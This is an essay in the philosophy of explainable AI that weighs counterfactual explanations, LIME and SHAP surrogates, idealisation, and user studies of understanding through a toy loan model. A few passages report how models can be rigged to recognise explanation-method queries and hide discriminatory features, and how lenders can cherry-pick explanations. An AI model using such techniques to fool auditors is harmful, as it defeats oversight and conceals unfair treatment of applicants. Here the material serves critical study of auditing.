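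### Changing the inputs

Some XAI tools let people change an applicant's details and see what the model would decide. Páez says that this "is not genuine counterfactual reasoning", because true counterfactual reasoning is theoretical and relies on knowing how the model works. In his view, people who tinker with a model can form only generalisations with a very weak inductive base.

This is hard to accept, because anyone with access to a model can run it on different inputs. Suppose the applicant asks what would have happened with five years of credit history. Running the model on (2, 5) gives a score of 10, so the lender would have approved the loan. Climate scientists, by contrast, have to reason from theory because they cannot rerun the last century with fewer greenhouse gases. Páez also says earlier in the same article that adjusting a system and watching the effects is an obvious source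 of causal knowledge.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, uses Judea Pearl and James Woodward's account of causation, on which something is a cause, roughly, if changing it would change the effect. By this standard, counterfactual explanations can identify real causes of a model's output, but they do not reliably identify all of them. The applicant who hears about the five years learns that history mattered, but may not know that income did too.

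They may also misjudge other people's chances. If they infer that the lender approves everyone with five years of history, they will wrongly expect it to approve a friend who has five years but an income of only 10,000, and who scores 5. If they infer that the lender requires five years, they will wrongly expect it to refuse someone with two years and an income of 50,000, who scores 10.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. "The window would not have broken if the ball had been slower" is helpful because it suggests that glass breaks above a certain speed. It may also be true that the window would have survived if the earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but this explains little to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Buijsman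 also cites an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a "banana", but classified the picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual about a blue shovel is true and very close to the original picture, but it is not obvious what rule to draw from it.

Buijsman therefore adopts Woodward's definition of explanation, which requires a generalisation as well as the actual values of the inputs. The generalisation must match the model, within some chosen margin of error, for the actual input and at least one other input that gives a different output. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation must combine counterfactuals with a causal equation that supports them.

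LIME's line passes Buijsman's test, because it gives the correct scores of 6 for the applicant and 10 for the same person with five years of history. But one explanation can be *deeper* than another if its generalisation is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. The lender's formula is deeper than LIME's line because it is exact for every applicant.

Páez is therefore right that isolated answers are a weak basis for generalising, but more questions can strengthen it. How many people need to ask depends on what they already know. Suppose an auditor knows that the score changes at a constant rate with either input when the other is fixed. Four queries are then enough to work out the formula. Combining incomes of 0 and 1 with histories of 0 and 1 gives scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the only formula of this type that fits is income times history. An auditor without this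 knowledge could test a thousand applicants and still miss an exception, such as a bonus for people with exactly 17 years of history. As Páez suspected, people need some theory to generalise safely, but they can still answer particular what-if questions and test a theory by tinkering.

Another problem is that changing one input on a screen leaves the others unchanged, while in life they may change too. The model would approve the applicant if their income rose to 40,000. But if they reached that income by moving to a country where their credit history restarted from zero, they would score 0. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, find that causal inference and XAI share the basic idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret it differently. Baron likewise distinguishes what causes a model's output from how the real features described by its inputs affect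 one another.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone advising applicants, but it does not support Páez's preference for understanding the whole model. An analyst who knows the formula perfectly may also not know that moving abroad would erase a credit history, because that is a fact about the world that cannot be found in the model.

### Whether functional understanding is enough

Páez gives three reasons why functional understanding is not enough. A model may have learned patterns that held in its training data but will not hold in future, a problem known as *dataset shift*. Designers may oversimplify explanations when they fit them to users' preferences. And after a harmful decision, nobody can assign responsibility if all they know is how accurate the model has been in the past.

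Functional understanding can include much more than knowledge of a model's track record, which is all the argument about responsibility takes it to be. If an auditor changes only an applicant's sex and the decision changes, the auditor has good evidence of discrimination without knowing anything about the mechanism. Functional methods can also give warning of dataset shift. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, discovered without examining their newsgroup classifier's internals that it relied on words such as "Posting", which were unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

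Oversimplification is a more serious worry, and psychological evidence supports it. People find functional explanations easy, and when they have to answer quickly, they are more likely to accept unwarranted ones, such as that water condenses to moisten the air. They also tend to overestimate how well they understand the mechanisms of everyday devices such as flush toilets. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld cite experiments in which this overestimation was greater among people who were thinking more abstractly, a style associated with reasoning about functions. Someone who knows roughly what a model responds to may therefore wrongly believe they know how it works. Functional understanding is also less useful for predicting a model's mistakes, as Claude's two routes for addition showed.

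For many purposes, though, these limits do not matter. Páez accepts that the rule "If you liked *x*, you might like *y*" may satisfy people who get book or film recommendations, because a bad suggestion does little harm and learning the mechanism takes effort. The same reasoning applies to some more important decisions, including the refusal of the applicant. If the standards of understanding depend on people's purposes, as Páez holds, functional understanding will sometimes be enough.

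### From the model to the world

Buijsman mentions an algorithm that calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The shadow helps explain the algorithm's output, but it does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. Scientists who use machine learning often want to understand the phenomenon a model predicts, and understanding the algorithm is not enough for that.

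Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that it may not even be necessary. Sullivan starts with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin occupy a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although a coin does not move just because it is in the minority. This is a *how-possibly* explanation: it shows how mild preferences could produce segregation. A *how-actually* explanation would show that they did so in a real city, which requires evidence about why people there moved. Limited evidence of this kind arrived only many years after Schelling's model.

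Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents *link uncertainty*, and argues that it limits what people can learn about the world from the model far more than opacity does. For example, people can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing whether it was run on a computer or a checkerboard.

Sullivan extends the argument to deep networks by comparing three that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so the network can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. This applies at least to moles on white skin, which most of the training images showed.

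Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It did well on schizophrenia but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did little to distinguish patients. This suggests that the model partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases. The model can provide hypotheses about why people fall ill, but these need further research.

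The last network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, it distinguished them correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan thinks it provides no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

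These cases show that the link matters, but they cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because the three networks hardly differ in opacity. In slides for *Put it to the Test*, Florian Boge and Axel Mosig distinguish understanding how a model works from understanding what it learns. Not knowing how a network multiplies its weights may well be harmless. But if nobody knows which features of a mole the network relies on, nobody can look for evidence that those features indicate cancer.

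Sullivan partly allows for this. A model would provide little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs, and saliency maps can reveal that a network is using something irrelevant, such as the snow behind a wolf. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* also argues that when mistakes would be more serious, researchers need both stronger external validation and more transparency.

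### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

It is tempting to think that scientists could close the gap between model and world by making their models more reliable and their explanations more faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would not work even if both were perfect. Their argument has five steps:

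1. To check whether a model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with what happens.
2. To check whether an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Two models can make identical predictions by different internal routes.
4. If only one of them works as the phenomenon does, both models and their explanations can still pass these checks perfectly.
5. So passing the checks does not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

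For example, suppose a plant's growth equals the light it gets times the water it gets, and the small network that multiplies by combining squares predicts that growth without error. A faithful explanation of the network would describe one unit for the sum of light and water and another for their difference, but a botanist would not find these two parts in the plant.

Oh and Jin also discuss a real case in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps faithfully showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. The X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different sources, so the markers helped the networks tell the two groups apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

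Researchers could catch this problem by testing at more hospitals, but they would miss a problem that was the same at every hospital. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A network that detects position and a network that detects disease will then agree about every patient, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. Researchers could distinguish the two networks by testing them on a sick patient who lies in the same position as healthy ones. To find or create such a case, they need to know something about disease and positioning that reliability and faithfulness do not supply.

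One could instead design a model so that its parts match the known causes of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the world, but only because the designers put that knowledge in. Where the design leaves the details open, the model may still work differently from the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin's argument does not challenge the use of accurate models for prediction. A doctor can be justified in relying on an accurate model's output without knowing whether the model works the way the disease does. An explanation of the model can also suggest how the phenomenon might work, but they say that even this requires outside support, such as an established theory, similar findings in systems scientists already understand, or the possibility of an experiment. Without such support, a scientist cannot tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

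A model that is wrong about a phenomenon's mechanism may still provide more understanding of it than they allow. They define a phenomenon's structure as its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, but their argument is strongest for mechanisms. If the plant model predicts growth correctly for every combination of light and water, including when someone deliberately changes them, the botanist can use it to correctly infer what would happen with more of either. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, the botanist then understands something about the plant, despite being wrong about its parts. This depends on light and water being causes of growth. An X-ray image is an effect of disease, so editing a shadow out of it may change the model's prediction but does not affect the disease.

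## When a false but simpler model gives understanding

A network that combines squares misrepresents the parts of a plant by accident. Scientists also put falsehoods into their models on purpose, to make the models easier to use or understand. Philosophers of science call these falsehoods *idealisations*. If false models help people understand gases and bats, false surrogate models may help them understand AI.

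The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure (P), volume (V) and temperature (T) to the amount of gas (n), with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect the result. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms for the interactions and seeing that they contribute almost nothing. At high pressure the law becomes inaccurate, and physicists use a more complicated equation.

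Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this success with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Both models are false, but the gas law's distortion makes almost no difference to the answer, whereas the nitrogen model distorted how much roads and farms each contributed, which was what people wanted to know.

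The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and says that a model need only be "true enough", where what counts as true enough depends on the context. The philosopher Angela Potochnik thinks idealisations help people see *causal patterns*, which are regularities with exceptions that would be hard to see in a complete description. Vampire bats, for example, have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain how this could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which players do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but Potochnik argues that the model has to leave them out to make the effect of returning favours visible.

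The London Tube map, which Sullivan also discusses, shows winding tunnels as neat lines but correctly marks where passengers can change trains. It is true enough for planning a train journey, but not for judging how long it takes to walk between two stations.

*Quasi-factivists* such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Kareem Khalifa, by contrast, hold that a model has to be mostly true of its target to provide genuine understanding, as Páez explains in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. They can accept false claims at the periphery, but not at the centre. Kvanvig says that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense".

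The two sides are closer than they seem. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact, but a physicist who uses it believes only that their interactions make little difference at low pressure, which is true. A quasi-factivist can say that she understands the gas because her central belief is true, and Elgin can say so because the law is true enough. They would disagree more about a student who takes the law literally. Many people who receive explanations of AI are in the student's position, since nobody has told them which parts of an explanation to take literally.

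### The charge of rationalisation

In an article on AI in health care, which Fleisher quotes, Boris Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods rationalise the predictions of opaque models. These methods give plausible reasons for a prediction, but the reasons need not be the actual ones or have any causal connection to it. Babic and colleagues call the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", because people are likely to think they understand the model better when they don't. Babic and Cohen (2023) later described the algorithms as "insincere-by-design".

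Cynthia Rudin distrusts post hoc explanations because she thinks they must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. A surrogate that gives the same output as the original for every input is an exception of sorts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this *functional equivalence* and distinguishes it from ordinary fidelity. The lender's formula is functionally equivalent to the small network that combines squares. But this exception supports Rudin's practical point, because a lender that had the formula would have no reason to keep the network.

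Fleisher states the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. It is also imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. A surrogate with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

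This conclusion is more modest than Babic and colleagues' own, since it leaves open that people may learn something from a surrogate, though not enough for XAI's purposes. Fleisher accepts premises 1 and 2, because researchers use surrogates for the very reason that they work more simply than the original. But the ideal gas law also works differently from its target and gives imperfect predictions, yet it provides understanding. If surrogates resemble idealised models, premise 3 is false.

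### Whether surrogates are idealised models

Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisation and argues that LIME has them all. The first is simplification, since a person can compute LIME's linear equation with pen and paper. Idealisations can also flag what does not matter, as the ideal gas law does by setting the effect of molecular interactions to zero. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a photograph that had little influence on its label. Finally, idealisations focus attention on one causal pattern among many. LIME uses only small changes to the input, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

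Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence that a distortion is an idealisation rather than a mistake. They are not proof, because anyone can invent a simple model that is false. The model also has to succeed in other ways, such as making good predictions.

Flagging is the weakest part of the comparison. LIME caps the number of features in an explanation. If an auditor allowed only one for the refused applicant, LIME would keep income, which has the larger slope:

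$$\text{score} \approx 6 + 3(\text{income} - 2)$$

Two more years of history would get the applicant the loan, but the explanation omits history, so the applicant might conclude that waiting would not help. LIME set the effect of history to zero because the auditor had asked for one feature, whereas physicists set molecular interactions to zero because they know that these hardly matter under the right conditions.

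LIME's designers deliberately chose straight lines, but they could not know how far a straight line would depart from a particular lender's model, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law will fail. As Sullivan points out, people who use the gas law also generally know enough physics to see where the idealisations are, while many people who receive explanations of AI know little about how machine learning works.

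Some deceptive explanations also have all three benefits. The lender described earlier relies on postcodes but tells applicants their income was too low. This explanation is simple, treats postcodes as irrelevant and focuses on something applicants may be able to change. It even predicts most decisions correctly. Its flaw is that postcodes made the difference, and people can find that out only by testing the lender's model.

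Fleisher considers the worry that XAI methods may produce just-so stories about models nobody understands, and replies that scientists also understand bats and the climate through imperfect models, which they judge by their predictive and explanatory success. If anything, AI models are easier to investigate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post hoc methods to the way human experts justify their intuitive judgements afterwards, but notes that researchers can systematically examine an AI model's internal states, which they cannot do with an expert's mind. Anyone who has the model can therefore check whether a surrogate is a good idealisation, though a refused applicant usually can't.

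Fleisher is right that premise 3 is false as a general claim, because a surrogate can provide understanding even if it works differently from the original model and matches it imperfectly. Fleisher claims no more than this. Whether a particular surrogate provides understanding depends on what it gets wrong.

### What "true enough" has to specify

The errors of LIME's full line for the refused applicant are easy to calculate. The line is 6 + 3(income − 2) + 2(history − 3), and subtracting it from the true score, income times history, leaves

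$$\text{error} = (\text{income} - 2)(\text{history} - 3)$$

The error is the product of the changes in the two inputs, so it is zero if only one input changes, however large the change. When both inputs change, the line can be badly wrong. For someone with an income of 60,000 and one year of history, the point (6, 1), the line gives 18 + 2 − 6 = 14, while the true score is 6. A person who trusted the line would expect the lender to approve this loan, but the lender would refuse it.

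A surrogate can estimate scores badly but predict decisions well, or the reverse. At (10, 10), the line gives 44 and the true score is 100, but both are above the pass mark of 10, so the line is right about the decision. At (2.5, 4), the line gives 9.5 and the true score is 10. The error is only half a point, but it would lead the applicant to wrongly expect a refusal.

For decisions, researchers often report fidelity as the percentage of cases in which the surrogate agrees with the original model. This can hide where the disagreements are. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 920 of 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are close to the threshold for approval:

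| Applicants | Number | Surrogate agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All others | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

Sixty of the 80 disagreements involve people near the threshold, who make up only a fifth of the applicants. The overall agreement rate of 92% may well be true enough for a manager who wants a rough idea of whom the lender approves. An applicant who just missed the threshold, and is deciding whether to pay off a debt or wait a year, should care about the 70% agreement rate near the threshold, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

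A surrogate that was less faithful overall could serve this applicant better. If it agreed with the model on 180 of the 200 people near the threshold and 700 of the 800 others, its overall fidelity would be only 88%, but it would match the model in 90% of the borderline cases.

High fidelity can also be worthless when most decisions are the same. If a lender refuses 900 of 1,000 applicants, the rule "The lender refuses everyone" has a fidelity of 90%, but applicants can't learn from it how to get a loan. Likewise, the high overall fidelity of TREPAN's decision trees doesn't show whether they were reliable for cases where the networks' decisions were close.

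Whether a surrogate is true enough depends on what it has to get right, for which cases, and how much error its users can tolerate. A lender's staff may need it only to predict the decision, while an applicant may need it to show what happens when two inputs change together.

The lender could also use the simple model to make some of the decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes *hybrid* models, in which a simple component such as a rule list handles some cases and an opaque one handles the rest. If the surrogate decided the 800 cases that are not close, it would be the actual decision model for those applicants, not an approximation of it. But 20 of those decisions would differ from the original model's, and an opaque model would still decide the 200 borderline cases.

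### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to XAI methods, but thinks someone has to show that a method's distortions are successful idealisations. *SIDEs*, short for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, is a framework for doing this. It has four stages:

1. **Purpose.** Researchers state what the explanation is for in its context, such as understanding a model, debugging it or helping someone get a different decision.
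2. **Idealisation practice.** They identify an established way of idealising that suits this purpose, and justify its use.
3. **Ideals and rules.** They state what the practice values and turn this into a test that the method can pass or fail.
4. **User-facing explanation.** They check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

An idealisation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together. For example, a method might pass a mathematical test and still mislead the people who use it.

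As a working hypothesis, Sullivan assumes that XAI methods practise *minimalist idealisation*, which the philosopher Michael Strevens developed for the sciences. A minimalist model isolates the factors that made a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that did not. Sullivan considers three rules that could test whether a surrogate does this:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the original model for every input.
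- *Elimination*: if one removes any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, the original model's decision stays the same.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some chosen threshold.

The one-feature explanation of the applicant's refusal shows how elimination works. It treats history as irrelevant, so removing history should not change the decision. Suppose the auditor replaces the applicant's history with the average for all applicants, five years. The score becomes 2 × 5 = 10 and the lender approves the loan, so the explanation fails. But if the auditor substitutes zero, the score is 0, the lender still refuses, and the explanation passes. To apply the rule, the auditor must therefore also decide what counts as removing a feature.

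Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealisations. In a comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so neither LIME nor SHAP satisfies map. They might satisfy a probabilistic version of map, but Sullivan thinks a probability of 0.8 may be too low if the aim is to identify causes. People who ask why a lender refused them want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

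Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, and relies on evidence that people can manipulate these methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose most important feature did not show up in explanations from LIME or SHAP. Both methods query a model with artificial variants of real cases, so a model that can recognise these variants can treat them fairly while discriminating against real people. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues altered images too slightly for people to notice or for the model's label to change, but the explanations changed a great deal.

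This evidence shows that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail with models that nobody has rigged. Map is also a very strict test. The ideal gas law would fail it, because its predictions for real gases are never exactly right. LIME is meant to match a model only near one case.

Sullivan's standard is also stricter than Fleisher's. Strevens allows a model to distort only what makes no difference, whereas Potochnik allows it to suppress real causes so that people can see a pattern among the others, as the model of the bats does. Fleisher relies on Potochnik to argue that LIME usefully focuses attention. By that standard, LIME may leave out history, even though it matters, if the applicant is interested only in income. Sullivan makes the verdict conditional on the minimalist hypothesis, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. But Sullivan is right to ask for a test,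 because without one anybody could defend a misleading explanation by saying that it focuses on a different pattern.

Counterfactual explanations seem safer because they come from running the original model. "With five years of history, you would have got the loan" is true of the lender's model. Sullivan replies that these methods still idealise, because they select a few counterfactuals as important from a very large number and often ignore how the inputs affect one another.

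Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. A method for understanding how a model behaves may treat income and history as independent if the model does. A method for *recourse*, which means telling people what they could do to get a different decision, also has to reflect how income and history are connected in real life. That requires a causal model of the world, which most recourse methods do not try to provide. Sullivan counts this as a failure of idealisation.

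Another failure is to present advice as an explanation. Suppose a lender refused a loan mainly because of the applicant's sex. Recourse methods suggest changes that a person can make, so they would leave out this reason and suggest, say, paying off a debt. The advice might be good, but an applicant who mistook it for the reason would not realise that the lender had discriminated. Sullivan thinks a recourse method may leave out the main reasons for a decision only if it is clear to applicants that they are receiving advice. Researchers make a related mistake when they judge recourse methods by how well people can predict the model's decisions instead of by whether the advice is feasible.

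### When methods disagree

Two XAI methods may explain the same decision differently. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Tests on real data confirmed that leading methods often disagree, across various models and types of data. The interviews revealed no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

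Some of these disagreements are only apparent. For the refused applicant, LIME gives income the larger slope, while SHAP can give history the larger share, depending on the comparison population. Both are correct, because LIME's slopes show how the score would change if the applicant's situation changed slightly, while SHAP's shares show why the applicant scored less than the average person. Relatedly, Fleisher's *Idealization and Explainable AI* suggests that the appropriate idealisations depend on the model and the audience, and that this can help people choose a method.

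Explanations can also disagree when they answer the same question. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that runs an approximate version of SHAP twice on the same case. The approximation uses random samples, so the two runs produce different sets of important features, and at least one of them is unreliable. Páez reports a similar problem with simple changes to the data. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to a model's inputs, a common preparatory step that did not affect its performance, and several methods then gave incorrect explanations.

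*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with developers choosing how much disagreement to allow. This could make the explanations more accurate if it pushed the model closer to linear. For a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP share is the slope multiplied by the person's distance from the average, so LIME and SHAP would give consistent explanations. But their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both rely on artificial variants and a rigged model can fool both.

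Sullivan suggests deliberately combining several XAI methods. Chemists do the same when they describe molecules with both valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory, which make incompatible assumptions but are useful for different things. A combination of methods might also be more resistant to attack. Attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and showing people many explanations can confuse them. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

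### Toy surrogate models

Páez thinks the fragility of local methods is a reason to combine them with global surrogates, especially ones that people without technical training can understand. Scientists use *toy models*, such as Schelling's checkerboard, to convey the basic idea of something complicated. Páez calls short rule lists and small decision trees *toy surrogate models*, but doubts that they fit either of the two usual kinds of idealisation.

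*Galilean* idealisations simplify a problem until scientists have the mathematics or computing power to restore the missing details. Restoring them to a surrogate would only recreate the opaque model. *Aristotelian* idealisations, which include Strevens's minimalist models, keep only the factors that made a difference. Páez argues that surrogates can't do this because many of them can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Machine-learning researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*. Páez attributes it to the lack of a known ground truth for surrogates to match.

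But a surrogate does have a ground truth, the original model. Two decision trees, one based on income and one on postcodes, may agree with a lender's model equally often. An auditor can find out which is right by changing only the postcodes and rerunning the model. The Rashomon effect is harder to avoid when the trees use the same features. For the lender's formula, many staircases with steps in different places approximate the curve equally well, though the original has no steps.

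Páez concludes that toy surrogates are tools that people should judge by how well they help someone use and reason about a model. They must approximate the original's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can understand them. The misleading explanation based on income might meet both conditions. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds that surrogates should be "causal enough" for their context. That might rule out the income explanation, but Páez also says that some contexts allow more tolerance for spurious correlations, and leaves open how to set the limit.

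One of Páez's examples is not really a surrogate. Jongbin Jung and colleagues produced a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only two features, age and previous failures to appear in court, but performed as well as random forests that used 64. However, they fitted the checklist to data about defendants, not to the forests' outputs. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each is right 90% of the time but they err on different people, they disagree in 20% of cases. The checklist could replace the forests, but it doesn't show how they reach their predictions.

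A better example is the decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, which classified patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. Páez thinks patients could use the tree to improve their lives, since it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects the classification. These changes do affect the classification, but patients want to avoid the illness, and whether the changes would help them do so is a medical question. Páez accepts that surrogates cannot supply the causal knowledge needed to answer it.

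### Choosing which explanation to give

An explanation can also mislead people without being false. Martens and colleagues list seven causes of bad explanations, and only one, unfaithfulness, concerns whether the explanation matches the model. The others include instability, irrelevance to the person's needs and cherry-picking. In their example of cherry-picking, a lender tells a woman that she would have got her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. This is true, but the lender knows that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man, and deliberately doesn't tell her. She can correctly answer a what-if question about her application without knowing that the model discriminates by sex.

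In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes intentional deception, such as fabricating or concealing information, from unintentional deception, which results from a method's limits or people's biases. In a grey area between the two, organisations know about a method's limits but ignore or exploit them. Tekkesinoglu warns that auditors and regulators may be unable to distinguish this from an honest choice of method.

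Disagreement between methods makes such choices easy. If the lender wants to avoid drawing attention to income, it can use SHAP with a comparison group for which history has the larger share. If it would rather not mention history, it can limit LIME to one feature. The lender could reasonably defend either choice, since SHAP needs some comparison group and short explanations are easier to read. An auditor could make such selection harder by requiring the lender to name its method, comparison group and purpose before it sees the results.

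## Whose understanding, and what user studies have measured

Sullivan's framework for separating idealisations from deception ends with a check that recipients of an explanation understand its purpose and limits. For this check, researchers have to decide who the recipients are, what they should be able to do, and how to find out whether they can do it. Researchers cannot test a pragmatic account of understanding until they settle these points.

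### Different questions for different people

How opaque a system is depends on the person, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that what someone needs to know about a system depends on their role. Zednik applies a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues to a bank's system for assessing loan risk. Tellers enter the data, back-office staff use the output to make decisions, and applicants are subject to those decisions. Developers built the system, which learned from the records of past borrowers, and regulators examine it.

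Zednik matches these roles to kinds of question that David Marr used in cognitive science. *What* questions are about which output the system gives for which input. *Why* questions are about which features of the world the system is responding to, and *how* questions concern its internal workings. A teller mainly needs answers to *what* questions, such as whether a date of birth starts with the year or the day. Back-office staff need to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk, and a regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Zednik counts both as *why* questions. Developers also need to know how the system works so they can change it.

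On this view, many people can understand a system adequately without looking inside it. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. It learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know this, and could learn it from a heat map that highlighted the clouds, but not from a list of the network's weights.

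A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need to know. Zednik says applicants ask "why" questions, not "what" questions. But the refused applicant may want to know whether five years of credit history would be enough, which is a "what" question because it asks about the output for a particular input. Another applicant may suspect discrimination and ask what the lender's model is responding to. The two applicants have the same role but need different explanations because they want to do different things.

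### Six abilities and how to test them

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) focus on what people should be able to do. They collected abilities that philosophers, psychologists, educational researchers and computer scientists associate with understanding, and sorted them into six clusters. Their example is an AI system that ranks job applicants for a hiring manager.

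| Ability | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The manager sees that "10" is April's rank | Ask what an output means |
| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | Ask which decisions, or which of two models, are flawed |
| Predicting | A careers consultant foresees that April will rank highly | Ask for the model's output in new cases |
| Intervening | April changes her application to improve her rank | Ask which changes to the input would alter a decision |
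| Explaining | The manager tells April why the system rejected her | Ask for the cause of a particular failure |
| Designing | A developer specifies a fair and accurate system from its parts | Ask someone to rebuild the system by setting its parameters by hand |

Predicting means reasoning forwards from input to output, whereas intervening usually means reasoning backwards. Someone who can work out that an income of 2 and a history of 5 gives a score of 10, the pass mark, can predict the lender's decision. To intervene, they have to start from the pass mark and find ways of reaching it.

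Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher abilities are usually harder to acquire. The order has exceptions, since a computer scientist might be able to explain how the system ranked April without knowing enough about the job to assess whether the ranking was reasonable. Not everyone should try to reach the top. If April suspects unfair treatment, she needs to be able to assess her own rejection. An auditor has to assess the system's decisions as a group and predict whether they will stay fair. A developer who finds that they are unfair has to intervene.

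Researchers had already tested several of these abilities. The designers of LIME, for instance, asked people which of two text classifiers would work better on new data, which tests the ability to assess a model. They also asked people to improve a classifier by removing unhelpful words, which tests the ability to intervene. But *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither experiment included a group without explanations. The participants did well, but they might have done equally well without LIME.

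A person can also pass a test without having the ability it measures, by repeating a memorised explanation or by guessing. Speith and colleagues recommend asking people to put explanations in their own words and to make predictions about a range of counterfactual cases. Adding questions makes guessing much less likely to succeed. Someone who guesses on every yes-or-no question has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, but only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

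### Writing the standard down

The six clusters do not specify which ability a particular person needs, or how much of it. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose that developers state this in an *understanding requirement* when they design a system. The requirement specifies who should understand what, for what purpose and in how much depth. It also specifies what help the person may use, what would count as evidence of understanding, how much the effort may cost, and who may revise the requirement and when.

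A requirement for the lender might apply to an adviser who tells refused applicants what would help them. The adviser must be able to say, with a calculator if needed, whether a given change in income and credit history would reverse a refusal. Passing the test requires being right about at least 18 of 20 new applicants, and the adviser must retake it whenever the lender changes its model. An adviser who had learned only LIME's line for one applicant might fail, because the line can be very inaccurate when both inputs change.

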